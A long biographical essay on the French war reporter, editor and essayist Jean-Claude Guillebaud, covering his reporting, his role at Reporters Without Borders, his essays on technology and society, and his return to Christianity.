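# Jean-Claude Guillebaud: war reporter, editor and essayist on technology and human nature

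## What did Guillebaud do as a reporter, and which wars did he cover?

Jean-Claude Guillebaud was a French war reporter who became a book editor, columnist and essayist. He was born in Algiers, in French Algeria, on 21 May 1944 and died in Angoulême, in south-western France, on 8 November 2025 (some notices give 7 November). He first became known for his newspaper dispatches from Africa, Asia and the Middle East. From the 1990s he reached a different public with long essays on contemporary society, in which he asked how the global economy, digital technology and genetics were affecting the idea of a human being. He was also president of Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom.

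Guillebaud was a war correspondent from 1968 to 1994, according to *Jean-Claude-Guillebaud* (2016), a short notice from the Prix Bayeux, a French award for war reporting. He reported for the Bordeaux regional daily Sud Ouest, the Paris daily Le Monde and the weekly Le Nouvel Observateur.

### Biafra

Guillebaud had meant to become a law professor, and he took work at Sud Ouest to pay for his studies. Then, in May 1968, student protests and a general strike brought France to a halt, and he gave up the idea of a university career. This account comes from a lecture he gave at Bourges in September 2007, which two listeners wrote down in Diocèse de Bourges' *Peut-on vivre sans croyances* (2007). The details call for some caution because the notes are second-hand and he was speaking nearly forty years after the events.

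Sud Ouest sent him to Biafra when he was 24, so he went between late May 1968 and May 1969. The Biafran war began in July 1967, after Nigeria's eastern region declared independence, and ended when the region surrendered in January 1970. The war caused what the Université de Genève calls the first "televised famine". In the summer of 1968, pictures of starving children reached homes across the West and set off an enormous relief effort.

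In the lecture, Guillebaud said that he discovered war, death, fear and Africa all at once in Biafra. He also met Bernard Kouchner there, the French doctor who later co-founded Médecins Sans Frontières. (The listeners' notes describe Kouchner as slightly younger than Guillebaud, but he was more than four years older.) At some point in Africa, Guillebaud was arrested, spent time in prison and received a death threat. In the notes, this comes directly after Biafra, without a country or year, so it may have happened on a later assignment.

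Guillebaud said that witnessing famine and suffering kept him from becoming cynical, because the people he wrote about did not know from one day to the next whether they would live. He was shocked when he returned to a country spared by war and found people indifferent to what he had just seen. He called this the "Roissy syndrome", after the Paris airport. The French, he said, lived as if on a balcony and grumbled about trivial things. According to the Diocèse de Bourges notes, he called himself fundamentally an optimist, unlike his friend, the philosopher Régis Debray, whom he described as very intelligent but a grumbler.

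### The Prix Albert-Londres

Guillebaud still worked for Sud Ouest in 1972, when he received the Prix Albert-Londres, the leading French prize for reporting. The prize goes to *grands reporters*, senior writers whom newspapers send on long assignments, often abroad and often to wars. *Grand reporter* is among the highest titles in French journalism.

The prize is named after Albert Londres, who became known between the world wars for investigating the penal colony in French Guiana, lunatic asylums and the trafficking of women to Buenos Aires. He died in 1932, when the liner bringing him back from the Far East caught fire and sank, and nobody ever learned what he had found on that last assignment. According to the journalist Annick Cojean in Politique Internationale's *Journalism*, his daughter Florise then gathered his close colleagues and other well-known reporters to found a prize in his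 memory.

The Prix Albert-Londres was first awarded in 1933. It honours French-speaking reporters aged 40 or under for the quality of their writing in articles from that year, according to *Le prix Albert-Londres* (2021), a reading list from France's national library (BnF). The prize added a category for film-makers in 1985 and one for books in 2017, but in 1972 the jury considered only the written press. War is a common subject among the winners. Henri de Turenne won in 1951 and published a book on Korea that year, and Yves Cuau won in 1968, the year of his book on the Six-Day War. But the prize has never required war reporting, and Alix d'Unienville won in 1950 with the diary of an air hostess.

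Guillebaud was 27 or 28, well under the age limit, and wrote for a provincial paper, Sud Ouest. The paper had a second prize-winner, Pierre Veilletet, within a few years. In a tribute to Veilletet, Reporters Without Borders (2013) recalled his 1975 series on the last days of Franco's rule in Spain.

It is unclear which of Guillebaud's articles won the 1972 prize. The BnF list covers only a selection of laureates and has no entry for that year. The article is probably identified in an anthology from the publisher Arléa, which presents the forty-three prizes of 1946 to 1989 with an introduction by the journalist Henri Amouroux, but the catalogue entry, Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense's *Grands reportages*, has no table of contents. The article may have been about Pakistan, which Guillebaud covered and which went to war with India in December 1971, or about Vietnam or Laos, which he also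 covered and where there was fighting in the same months.

### Le Monde and the wars of the 1970s

After the prize, Guillebaud moved to Le Monde as a grand reporter. The Bourges notes put his time there at almost 15 years, but it was eleven at most, since he was at Sud Ouest in 1972 and had become a book editor by 1983. About fifteen years passed between his reporting from Biafra and his departure from Le Monde, so he or his listeners may have combined his time at the two newspapers.

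*Jean-Claude Guillebaud*, an author page from his British publisher, Verso Books, lists Biafra, Laos, Vietnam, Pakistan and Israel among the wars he covered. It describes him as one of Le Monde's leading foreign correspondents, but the list also includes his work for Sud Ouest. He certainly covered Biafra for that paper, and in all likelihood Pakistan too, since the country's only full-scale war of the period was in 1971, when its eastern half became Bangladesh.

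At Bourges, Guillebaud singled out two further upheavals, the Lebanese civil war and the Iranian revolution. He said that in Lebanon, where the war began in 1975, savagery rose out of a cultivated society. The Iranian revolution had its roots in religion and culture, and he thought it quite unlike earlier revolutions for liberty. He said that such events left him with questions a reporter in the field could not answer, and he resigned from Le Monde, where he was a star, to think.

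The dates from the Prix Bayeux imply that Guillebaud kept covering wars, now for Le Nouvel Observateur, for about a decade after he took up editing.

### Books that grew out of the reporting

Guillebaud's first book, published in 1969, was a portrait of a local politician, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, the mayor of Bordeaux, who became prime minister that year. His next books came out of his reporting assignments. *Les Jours terribles d'Israël* (1974) appeared within months of the October 1973 war, which began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. *Les Confettis de l'Empire* (1976) is about the scattered territories that France kept after its colonial empire ended, the "confetti" of the title. One of them, Djibouti, became independent the following year.

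Guillebaud published two travel books in 1980, *Un voyage vers l'Asie* and *Un voyage en Océanie*. The next, *Le Voyage à Kéren*, came out in 1988, after a gap that coincides with his first years as an editor. Keren is a town in Eritrea, which was then fighting for independence from Ethiopia. The book won the Prix Roger Nimier, a literary prize. Open Library files his work under both travel and politics, and the places it lists include Ethiopia, Vietnam and the Pacific islands.

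Guillebaud went back to Vietnam with the photographer Raymond Depardon for *La Colline des Anges: Retour au Viêt Nam* (1993), which appeared eighteen years after the war ended. Both men had covered the war. Depardon had made his name with pictures of the fighting in Algeria and Vietnam and had helped found the photo agency Gamma, according to the bookseller World of Books' page *Livres par Jean-Claude Guillebaud*. The book's title means "Hill of Angels", the usual translation of Con Thien, an American outpost just south of the line that divided the two Vietnams.

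Guillebaud returned to the subject of political violence in 2010 with *Sont-ils morts pour rien ?*, a book on half a century of political assassinations. He wrote it with Jean Lacouture, who had himself been a grand reporter at Le Monde.

### *Le Tourment de la guerre*

His last large book on the subject, *Le Tourment de la guerre* (2016), appeared while France was in shock. Jihadist gunmen had killed many people in Paris in January and November 2015, and President François Hollande had told parliament that the country was at war. Guillebaud began from Islamic State's videos of hooded executioners and prisoners in orange. In a passage that opens the blurb on the bookseller Readzis' page for the book, he asks whether people faced with such violence can stand firm without becoming barbarians themselves. The older, underlying puzzle, which he calls a prodigious enigma, is why men have always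 made war and loved making it. To explore it, he drew on his memories as an officer's son and a reporter, read widely in the history of war and visited the sites of great battles.

He presented his answer to a Protestant audience in Paris on 20 May 2016, the evening before a study day on whether France was really at war. Frédéric Rognon, a philosopher at the Protestant theology faculty in Strasbourg, summed up the argument in the Fédération protestante de France's *Sommes-nous vraiment en guerre* (2016). Guillebaud held that anyone who wants to contain war must first admit that it attracts people. It diverts them from ordinary life but also repels them, often both at once. In his view, pacifists who see only the horror of war misjudge what they are opposing.

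Rognon's reservation was that Guillebaud piles up increasingly sordid details until the reader feels nauseated. He suggested that the effect might be deliberate, since a reader who is disgusted but keeps reading has felt the ambivalence that the book describes. That reading is generous, because it would excuse almost any amount of gore.

Guillebaud flatly denied that France was at war. He thought it absurd and irresponsible to proclaim that it was, because the word "war" calls up images that have nothing to do with what the French were living through. He thought leaders should reassure people instead of frightening them. He said the world faced violence on a global scale, but he would not call it a third world war.

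Other speakers at the study day were less categorical. The sociologist Jean-Paul Willaime shared the worry about the word, and asked whether talk of war conceded too much to Islamic State by adopting its view of events. But he also pointed out that French soldiers were killing, and sometimes dying, in the Middle East and Africa, and he preferred to speak of war abroad and a struggle against terrorism at home. A retired general, Jean-François Collot d'Escury, instead considered the phrase "fourth world war", counting the Cold War as the third. Rognon concluded that the word does not apply if war means a conflict between states and their regular armies, but does if it covers the newer forms, in which an army fights elusive groups with no front line and no end in sight. Guillebaud's denial that this is war is therefore weakest as a description, given the operations abroad. His argument about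 the word's effect on a frightened public is stronger, and holds under either definition.

Rognon also picked out several grounds for hope in the book. One is that people who have stopped seeing an enemy as human, as they must before they can kill him, can learn to see him as human again. Guillebaud noted that the first ten years of this century had been less deadly than any of the previous fourteen decades. Rognon added that falling death tolls mean little to a victim. The comparison is a useful corrective to panic, but it stops before the Syrian civil war, in which Islamic State grew strong.

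Finally, Guillebaud put his trust in those who refuse violence, whom he called peacemakers or *refusants*. He thought their aversion to violence came from what remains of Christianity in Western societies. Rognon observed that the sociologist Philippe Breton had already given *refusants* a quite different technical sense in a 2009 book, which Guillebaud did not take into account. This objection does not affect Guillebaud's practical advice that a society should not fight without regard to the consequences and should guard against imitating its enemies' cruelty.

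In the same year Guillebaud chaired the jury of the Prix Bayeux-Calvados, the award for war correspondents, at its twenty-third edition.

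## What did he do as an editor, a columnist and president of Reporters Without Borders?

### Editor at Seuil and Arléa

According to the Diocèse de Bourges notes, Jacques Fauvet, the director of Le Monde, did not understand why Guillebaud resigned from the paper. Fauvet stepped down in 1982, so Guillebaud resigned that year at the latest. In 1983 Guillebaud became an editor at Éditions du Seuil, a Paris publisher with a strong list in the human sciences, the French term for fields such as sociology, anthropology, history and psychoanalysis.

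Seuil put him in charge of that list. He said at Bourges that the job was just what he needed, since he was editing major authors whose work gave him plenty to think about. These authors are not named in the notes, but the sociologist Edgar Morin, who complained that specialists had broken knowledge into pieces, is mentioned there. Seuil published Morin's main work, *La Méthode*, and Guillebaud may well have worked on the two volumes that appeared in 1986 and 1991, when he was there.

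According to the notes, Guillebaud was an editor from 1983 to 1995. In that time he published *Le Voyage à Kéren* (1988), the Vietnam book with Depardon (1993) and two articles on the media, so the notes' statement that he wrote nothing during 12 or 13 years of conferences cannot be literally true. He had not yet written the kind of long essay that later made his name. The first of these, *La Trahison des Lumières*, came out in 1995 from Seuil, which had also published most of his books of reporting.

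Guillebaud also helped to found a smaller house, Arléa, in 1986. It published *Le Voyage à Kéren*, probably among its first thirty titles judging by the ISBN, and later his *L'Esprit du lieu* (2002). The catalogue of Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense lists Arléa as the publisher of a 1989 anthology of Albert-Londres prize reports, a pocket-sized paperback of 665 pages. But the book belongs to the series Points Actuels and has an ISBN from Seuil's range, so Guillebaud's two employers evidently shared its publication.

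### President of Reporters Without Borders

Four journalists founded Reporters Without Borders in Montpellier, in southern France, in June 1985. One of them, Robert Ménard, had started a pirate radio station and a local magazine, and he ran the organisation until 2008. It followed the model of Médecins Sans Frontières (Dwornik, 2023, *Reporters Without Borders*), and its first aim was to make the public aware of disasters in the Third World. It began defending jailed journalists a little later. In May 1987 Ménard set up a second body, an observatory that recorded attacks on press freedom. Local and regional government and private donors paid for it.

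The two bodies merged on 23 June 1989. Ménard became executive director and Guillebaud president, with Rony Brauman, the president of Médecins Sans Frontières, as vice-president. They had eight full-time staff.

Reporters Without Borders dates Guillebaud's presidency from 1987, two years before the merger. Its date is probably more accurate, because Dwornik's chronology is not always reliable. For example, she lists a protest over the murder of Norbert Zongo, a journalist from Burkina Faso, among the events of 1989, but he was killed in December 1998. Guillebaud may already have been president and kept the post after the merger.

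Reporters Without Borders became much more visible in 1989. It joined in the bicentenary celebrations of the French Revolution and, with Médecins Sans Frontières, published a world atlas of freedoms, *Atlas mondial des libertés*, which Guillebaud wrote. It also published a survey of press freedom in 206 countries. This was probably the catalogue that Dwornik describes, which covered freedom of information, the independence of the main media and the dangers of reporting.

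On 25 October 1989 the organisation announced a sponsorship campaign for journalists in prison. French newspapers and broadcasters agreed to publicise individual cases, so that the French public would learn about prisoners they had never heard of and the governments holding them would know that people were watching. One of the first protests was for Win Tin, a Burmese journalist and opposition politician whose sentences came to 20 years and who was not released until 2008. This kind of publicity works best on governments that care about their reputation abroad, and Burma's generals cared very little about theirs.

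The campaign grew into a day of action on 20 April 1991, which the organisation declared the first International Press Freedom Day. Radio and television stations broadcast clips about imprisoned journalists, newspapers devoted their editorials to the subject, and advertising agencies published statements by well-known people. The French minister Catherine Tasca and UNESCO's director-general, Federico Mayor, supported the event. The organisation also published its first annual report on press freedom that day.

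Less than two weeks later, on 3 May, some 60 African journalists meeting in Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, made a similar appeal. UNESCO took up the question at its general conference that November and chose their date. Reporters Without Borders gave up its own date, 20 April, after a German delegate pointed out that it was Hitler's birthday. In 1993 the United Nations proclaimed 3 May World Press Freedom Day.

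The organisation also expanded abroad during Guillebaud's presidency. It opened a Spanish branch in August 1989 and, from 1990, added others in Switzerland, Belgium, Germany and Italy. In 1992 it won the European Commission's Lorenzo Natali Prize for defending human rights and democracy.

### His criticism of the media

Guillebaud was by then publicly criticising the media whose help the organisation relied on. He made his case in two articles for intellectual reviews, "Les médias contre le journalisme" ("The media against journalism") in Le Débat in 1990 and "Les médias contre la démocratie" ("The media against democracy") in Esprit in 1993. He distinguished the media, an industry, from journalism, a practice. The first title puts the two in conflict. A company that sells audiences to advertisers may have no use for slow, careful reporting, and may even obstruct it.

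He rejected both submission to the media and contempt for them, and the distinction between journalism as a practice and the media as an industry helps explain why. People who submit accept whatever the industry sells as a fair picture of the world, while people who despise the media altogether dismiss good reporters along with the business that employs them. But the practice needs the industry's money. A newspaper company paid for Guillebaud's own months in Biafra and Vietnam.

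He had recent events to draw on. In December 1989, during the Romanian revolution, television stations around the world showed mass graves said to hold victims of the secret police. Within days the scene turned out to be fabricated. Western newsrooms had broadcast the story freely, with no censor forcing them to.

Reporters Without Borders held a symposium on journalistic ethics in Paris, which Dwornik dates to April 1990. Its partners were Le Nouvel Observateur and the French state secretariat for humanitarian action, then headed by Bernard Kouchner, whom Guillebaud had met in Biafra. Dwornik says the Romanian affair and the Gulf War prompted the symposium, but Iraq did not invade Kuwait until August 1990, so either the symposium took place later or Romania alone prompted it. Ménard led on the defence of journalists, while Guillebaud and Brauman dealt with the abuse of press freedom by those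 who enjoy it.

### The dispute with Ménard

That division of labour became a dispute about the organisation's purpose. Ménard wanted it only to defend journalists. Guillebaud wanted it to put as much effort into addressing the failings of the media in rich countries, including France, as into fighting censorship elsewhere, and he started a campaign to get the media to criticise themselves.

Ménard was candid about his reasons in the words that Dwornik quotes. He said that condemning ethical and financial abuses in France would risk alienating some journalists, offending the heads of the big media companies and taking on powerful business interests. The organisation had therefore decided to condemn attacks on the press in Bosnia and Gabon, and the "ambiguities" of the Algerian and Tunisian media, but not French excesses.

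This made tactical sense. The sponsorship campaign and the press freedom day both depended on free airtime and column space from the companies that Guillebaud wanted to criticise, and a quarrel with them in Paris could have deprived a prisoner in Rangoon of his only publicity. A state that locks up a reporter is also obviously different from a television channel that broadcasts a false story, and a small organisation might reasonably decide to deal only with the first.

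But Ménard's own examples undermine that defence. An organisation that criticises Tunisian media for their ambiguity is already judging journalists' work, as well as protecting them from the state. If it does that abroad, it needs a reason not to do it in France, and the only reasons Ménard gave were about whom it could risk offending. Guillebaud had the better case on principle, but he seems to have had no answer to the practical question of who would carry the campaigns if French editors withdrew.

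Guillebaud left on 9 February 1993. Ménard then softened his position a little and created a French desk within the European bureau to monitor attacks on press freedom in France. This met only part of Guillebaud's demand, because the desk did not cover the French press's own conduct.

Brauman, who also disagreed with Ménard's direction, left in January 1995, partly because of a dispute about Rwanda. The argument was again about whether to protect journalists or to improve what the public hears. The Swiss section wanted to set up a radio station in Rwanda, with support from the UN refugee agency, to provide reliable information and counteract the genocide. Ménard preferred to help individual journalists and refused. The Swiss section broke away and created the Hirondelle Foundation, which took over the station.

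The organisation set up an advisory committee on professional ethics only after Ménard stepped down in September 2008, more than fifteen years after Guillebaud had left. Ménard's successor, Jean-François Julliard, also had the organisation monitor violations in developed countries, including France.

### The columns

Guillebaud went on criticising the media in a weekly column for TéléObs, the television supplement of Le Nouvel Observateur. In November 2010 he also took over the historian and journalist Jacques Julliard's column in the main magazine, but he was still writing for TéléObs five years later. He had a weekly column on French society and politics in the Catholic magazine La Vie, and wrote editorials for Sud Ouest, the paper where he had started.

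Guillebaud's December 2015 column *Oui, tout peut s’effondrer* is a good example of how he worked. It starts from an edition of *Continent sciences*, a weekly science programme on the public radio station France Culture, that he had heard on 23 November. The guests were two researchers, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who had written *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, a book on the possible collapse of industrial civilisation. He bought the book at once and read it, and most of the column summarises its argument.

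He opens by complaining that serious political debate on television and radio is disappearing from the slots reserved for it. He writes that it now turns up in unexpected places such as science broadcasts, away from the ritual and bluster of the "big" programmes. As he had before, he scorns the showpiece programmes and praises good radio, in this case 55 minutes from one week's listening. According to the Diocèse de Bourges notes, he made a related complaint at Bourges in 2007, when he said the big media were wrong to invite eminent scientists and then question them on subjects they knew no more about than anyone else. Servigne and Stevens, by contrast, had come to talk about their own research.

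Guillebaud passes on the argument that a globalised industrial economy is a complex system, dependent on countless connections between its parts. It can absorb many shocks by reorganising itself, much as a brain does after an injury. But at some point it crosses a threshold, perhaps only slightly, and may then collapse almost at once. He lists nine limits that scientists have defined for the planet, including climate, biodiversity, fresh water and the acidity of the oceans, and reports that humanity has already passed four.

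Here the summary confuses the nine limits with points at which a system suddenly gives way. The scientists who defined the limits set them at the edge of a safe zone, with a margin, and the risk rises beyond that edge. If the limits were points of collapse, passing four of them should already have brought the collapse that the book only calls possible. He also overstates the loss of birds when he writes that Europe has lost half of them in thirty years. Farmland birds fell by that much, but the decline across all species was much smaller. He cites no scientist who disagrees with the book.

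He then asks why people do not act on such findings. Drawing again on the book, he answers that people filter out information that would upset their picture of the world, so they can refuse to admit that endless growth on a finite planet is suicidal. He stresses that Servigne and Stevens do not give in to gloom, and that the worst is not certain.

In the last part of the column, Guillebaud makes his own political argument. Paris was hosting the UN climate conference, COP21, under the state of emergency that followed the November attacks, and the authorities had prevented and suppressed demonstrations. Guillebaud thought that they were confusing terrorists with people who were trying to sound a warning, and that ordinary citizens had understood the urgency better than their governments. He wrote during the conference, so he could not take into account the Paris Agreement, which governments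 adopted on 12 December, two days before the column appeared.

A footnote names Seuil as the book's publisher. Guillebaud does not mention in the column that he had worked there as an editor or that Seuil had published most of his essays.

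## Why did he turn from reporting to essays on ideas?

In his 2007 lecture at Bourges, Guillebaud divided his life into three stages: journalist, editor and writer. He gave up reporting for editing because he wanted time to think about questions he could not answer in the field. Some concerned the upheavals in Lebanon and Iran, and others the computer revolution, which he said began around 1970. The savagery in Lebanon raised the problem of evil, which he considered a spiritual matter. According to the Diocèse de Bourges notes, he had to go back to anthropology and sociology to understand what he had seen.

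Guillebaud credited his move from editing to writing to a remark by the philosopher Michel Serres. At conferences during his years as an editor, he had noticed that academics confine one another to their specialities. Serres told him that he came "from journalism, that is to say from nowhere", and could therefore hunt without a licence. Guillebaud took this as permission, although it sounded like a put-down.

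The stages in this account overlapped a good deal. He published an essay on ideas, *Les Années orphelines*, in 1978, while he was still at Le Monde, and he kept covering wars until 1994. The notes also list Rwanda, with Lebanon and the Shoah, among the events that raised the problem of evil, but the Rwandan genocide took place in 1994, more than ten years after he left the paper, so it cannot have been a reason for leaving. He seems not to have mentioned his quarrel with Robert Ménard at Reporters Without Borders, although it ended two years before his first long essay came out and may have given him the time and a motive to write it.

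A "faith and culture" group and the Reformed Church of France had organised the lecture, on whether people can live without beliefs, and his book about returning to Christianity came out the same year. An account of his life in which war raised spiritual questions and study led him back to religion suited both the lecture and the book. His stated reason could still be true. He was already writing about ideas as a reporter, which makes it easier to believe that he left to have time for them.

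### Jacques Ellul

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a historian of law in Bordeaux, a Protestant lay theologian and a critic of technology. From 1954 he argued that "technique" drives modern society more than economics or politics does. He used the word for the search for the most efficient method in every field, not just for machines. According to Rognon's summary of the theory in *Générations Ellul* (2012), technique grows by its own momentum until means replace ends, and nobody can keep its good uses while discarding the destructive ones. Computers then join the separate techniques into one system, through which both innovations and breakdowns spread. Ellul thought only Christian faith could resist this system, because faith rests on a God who stands outside the system.

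Ellul very probably taught Guillebaud. He was professor of the history of institutions at the Bordeaux law faculty from 1944 to 1980, and in the 1960s Guillebaud was preparing to become a law professor while working for a Bordeaux newspaper. If he studied in the same city, he could hardly have avoided Ellul, whose subject was a standard part of a French law degree. Rognon includes him among sixty heirs of Ellul's thought, and Guillebaud told de Vulpillières (2017), who interviewed him for La Vie, that he had always been close to Ellul. Neither statement proves that he attended Ellul's lectures. They also had later points of contact, since Ellul wrote articles for Sud Ouest and Seuil published his *La Subversion du christianisme* (1984) and *La Raison d'être* (1987) when Guillebaud was an editor there.

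Ellul and Guillebaud reacted very differently to May 1968. Some of Ellul's students hoped he would be a French version of Marcuse, the philosopher many student rebels admired, but according to Petaux (2023), in *Synthese finale du colloque Ellul*, Ellul saw the events as an uninteresting shambles. For Guillebaud, the events ended one career and began another. He came closer to Ellul's view thirty years later, when he criticised what his own generation had made of sexual freedom.

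Guillebaud took from Ellul the suspicion that technology follows its own course unless somebody stops it, and the idea that the Gospel is subversive, but he did not take Ellul's view of politics. Ellul served for six months as a deputy mayor of Bordeaux after the Liberation, then never voted again, and concluded that experts and technicians make the real decisions. Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, observes that Ellul's work offers more to individuals than to collective action. Guillebaud, by contrast, told his audience at Bourges to face economic, digital and genetic change as citizens, and saw as many promises in it as threats. His view is more encouraging than Ellul's, but it doesn't explain how citizens' protests could succeed if the technical system absorbs every protest against it, as Ellul believed.

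### Girard and the scholars he met as an editor

Guillebaud's 2007 book draws on René Girard, whom the Bourges notes do not mention. Girard, a French thinker who taught in the United States, held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals. When the rivalry threatens to tear a group apart, its members restore peace by turning together on a scapegoat they believe is guilty. In Girard's reading, the Gospels expose this mechanism because they tell the story from the side of an innocent victim. Guillebaud quotes his claim that what remains Christian in modern societies is what stops them from exploding. Guillebaud had reported on wars for 25 years, and this case for Christianity started from violence and could be weighed by a reader who did not believe in God.

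Guillebaud's debt to Girard probably predates 2007. A chapter of his 1998 book is titled "Depuis la fondation du monde" ("Since the foundation of the world"). The phrase comes from Matthew's Gospel, but French readers of the time would have known it from the title of Girard's most famous book, published in 1978.

As an editor, Guillebaud also discovered "systemic thought", his term for a loose collection of physicists, sociologists, economists and mathematicians who believed that a new world was coming into being and that no single discipline could explain it. Edgar Morin complained that knowledge was divided, and Guillebaud compared it to a mirror broken into a thousand pieces. The systemic thinkers all opposed reductionism, the belief of some geneticists or economists that their own field accounts for everything. Guillebaud said he had fought it at conferences in the United States, in Brazil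 and at Cerisy-la-Salle, a château in Normandy where French intellectuals hold week-long colloquia.

He illustrated the point with a saying he attributed to Mark Twain, that a man with a head shaped like a hammer sees every problem as a nail. The psychologist Abraham Maslow made the comparison famous in 1966, and nobody has found it in Twain's work. Serres predicted the "illiterate Nobel Prize", a scientist who is brilliant in one field and ignorant outside it. The notes give the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes as an example, which is odd, because de Gennes was known for moving between fields.

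Guillebaud took his method from these people. Each of his long essays crosses half a dozen disciplines, which he could do because he answered to no university department. But in *Jean-Claude Guillebaud, Le principe d'humanité*, a review of his 2001 book, the Montreal philosopher Ryoa Chung (2002) found that his impressive learning rested mostly on secondary sources and that mistakes were bound to slip in.

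### The essays of 1978 to 1999

*Les Années orphelines* ("The Orphan Years") is about Guillebaud's own generation in the decade after May 1968. He wrote it in his early thirties. The title suggests people who had lost the beliefs they grew up with and not found new ones. Seventeen years later he wrote about that condition again and gave it a name.

Guillebaud subtitled *La Trahison des Lumières* (1995) an "inquiry into contemporary disarray". The French word for inquiry, *enquête*, is also what a reporter calls an investigation. By disarray he meant that a society no longer shares any moral and political bearings. He argued that Western societies were betraying the values of the Enlightenment while claiming to stand for them. Chung describes him as claiming the Enlightenment's humanist inheritance for himself, and he was not writing against it. The library record gives the period covered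 as 1989 to 1995, starting with the year the Berlin Wall fell and the West lost the rival against which it had defined itself. The book won the Prix Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

By the time he spoke at Bourges, he had a much broader explanation for the disarray. He thought humanity was going through a change on the scale of the first permanent settlements, 12,000 or 13,000 years ago, or of the age of the Buddha, which the philosopher Karl Jaspers called "axial". Earlier changes had taken two or three centuries, he said, but this one had taken twenty years, too fast for anyone to form the concepts needed to understand it. His friend Régis Debray considered the new world unthinkable. Guillebaud replied that people had not thought it through yet, and this gave him a reason to write essays instead of dispatches. The recent change was indeed faster, but his figures are unreliable because the move to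 settled farming took thousands of years.

*La Tyrannie du plaisir* (1998), which won the essay prize of the Prix Renaudot, is about the sexual revolution. On the back cover of the 2007 paperback, Guillebaud says the question is what place prohibition has in a modern society. He writes that people lived for nearly a generation under the illusion that this question had gone away, and that a "strange and tumultuous disarray" was replacing the illusion as it faded. He complains that specialists in history, psychoanalysis, theology, demography, economics and criminology all study sexuality but hardly communicate with each other, and he promises to go through these fields patiently and produce his evidence.

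The table of contents outlines the argument. The first part looks at the present, thirty years after 1968, with chapters on how capital profits from sex and whether pleasure has become a chore. This explains the title, since a freedom that people had won against authority had become something the market expected of them. In the historical middle part, Guillebaud disputes the picture of a carefree pagan antiquity spoiled by Christianity, and distinguishes the Jewish and Christian view of the flesh from what he calls the true invention of puritanism. The last part, "A logic of solitude", covers the judges and doctors who now rule on matters once settled by shared custom, then feminism, homosexuality and the family.

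A year later, in *La Refondation du monde* (1999), Guillebaud asked what a society could rebuild on. He proposed six values: the taste for the future, equality, reason, the universal, liberty and justice. The publisher's summary contrasts them with things people were being told to accept, including government by opinion poll and a new dogmatism of the market or of "technoscience" (scientific research inseparable from technology and money). It also describes a "principle of humanity" that is foundering. Guillebaud used that phrase as the title of his next book, and "the taste for the future" as the title of the one after it.

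Technoscience entered Guillebaud's work gradually. According to Chung, he first criticized its direction in *La Trahison des Lumières* and *La Refondation du monde*. Both books treated it as one symptom among others of the disarray, and only in 2001 did he give it a whole book. He came to technology through a concern about lost values, which helps explain why he later treated genetics and computing as moral questions first and technical ones second.

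### "Abbé Guillebaud"

According to Chung, some French intellectual circles began to call him "abbé Guillebaud" (*abbé* is a French form of address for a Catholic priest) because they disliked what he had written about the sexual revolution, which his own generation had led. The nickname implied that a veteran of 1968 had started preaching chastity.

He had tried to head off this charge on the book's cover, where he wrote that debates about sex always end in a choice between "trumpeting permissiveness" and "nostalgic moralism", and that he refused to make it. The nickname was unfair to the book, which asks which prohibitions a society needs without demanding the old ones back, and whose chapters on history criticise puritanism as well as permissiveness. It was also premature, because Guillebaud (2021) wrote in a column for La Vie that he had been trying to become a Christian again for twenty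 years, which puts the start at about 2001, some three years after the book.

The critics had a better case about his manner, which could sound moralistic even though he rejected moralism as a doctrine. Chung thought readers of the 2001 book could not help being irritated at times by its preaching tone, though she added that nobody could accuse him of hypocrisy, since he made his position plain.

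### The return to Christianity

In 2007 he announced that he was a Christian, which gave his critics some satisfaction. That year Albin Michel, rather than his usual publisher, Seuil, first published his 182-page book *Comment je suis redevenu chrétien* ("How I Became a Christian Again"). A Spanish translation followed in 2008. He wrote the book partly in response to growing hostility to Christianity among educated people, who in his view often knew very little about it.

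He describes his return to Christianity as a passage through three concentric circles. The outermost is the history of ideas. He had come to believe that the values the modern West is proudest of, such as human rights, the worth of the individual and the idea of progress, come from the Bible. In the middle circle, he came to see the Gospel as a text that undermines every established order. This made him feel more Christian than Catholic, and closer to liberation theology, the Latin American movement that reads the Gospel from the perspective of the poor, than to the Church hierarchy. At the centre is belief itself. He presents it as a decision that reasoning cannot make for anyone, and he admitted that he had not fully made it.

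The outer circle alone does little to show that Christianity is true. Human rights may owe a great deal to Christianity even if it is false, just as chemistry owes a great deal to alchemy. Guillebaud seems to have accepted this, since he kept faith as a separate step. His remarks about the Church are also open to objection, because he thought the institution was always tempted by dogmatic repression, yet granted that it had handed down the message he valued. Ten years later he was more balanced, and told de Vulpillières that Christianity had lasted because it had both an institution and dissidents.

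His story differs from the classic accounts of conversion. In *Le récit de conversion*, Rico-Yokoyama describes how the Puritans of New England told of recognising their sins, falling into despair and, often, one decisive event. She suggests that such accounts, however private they seem, follow what the public of the time expects. Guillebaud describes years of reading rather than a night of revelation. This may well be how it happened, but it was also the version that secular French readers were most likely to take seriously, because they would respect an argument more readily than a vision.

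The book was an unexpected success. According to surveys that Rico-Yokoyama cites, the share of French people who called themselves Catholic had fallen from 87% in the 1970s to 64% in 2009, and only 4.5% went to church every Sunday. Yet public professions of faith were becoming common enough for Le Nouvel Observateur to run a feature in 2011 on the "coming out" of Catholics. Theologians also took notice, and Lebeau (2007), in *J.-Cl. Guillebaud*, gave the book five pages in the Nouvelle revue théologique. Guillebaud recalled that people asked him where he had found the courage. He thought this was nonsense, because Christians in Syria and Iraq needed courage, while in France he risked only a few jokes.

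At Bourges he defended belief more generally, arguing that people need to believe in something to avoid becoming victims of processes that nobody controls, such as the economy. He borrowed an image from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who described belief as a bridge over an abyss of doubt that it does not fill. Fundamentalists, Guillebaud said, secretly doubt that the bridge will hold, so they rush over with their eyes shut, or in a tank with machine guns. Others walk across calmly, in small steps, and keep asking questions.

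He used the same image in 2017, after publishing *La Foi qui reste*, his second short book on the subject. He told de Vulpillières that a reasonable Christian has a duty to submit his faith to critical reason, and gave Ellul as his model. He said Ellul came from an atheist family, converted at 18 and then spent a year reading anti-Christian writers to see whether his faith was solid. Rognon's biography gives a more complicated account, in which the father was a sceptic from an Orthodox background, the mother was a Protestant who did not practise, and Ellul resisted his conversion for two years before he confirmed it in 1932. Either way, the exercise tests whether a believer can listen to the objections and go on believing, more than whether the belief is true. Guillebaud never explained what result would have made him give up his faith.

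In the 2021 column, Guillebaud called faith a project and admitted that he sometimes had doubts. He also wrote that he disliked people who declare themselves Christians as if being Christian were a diploma.

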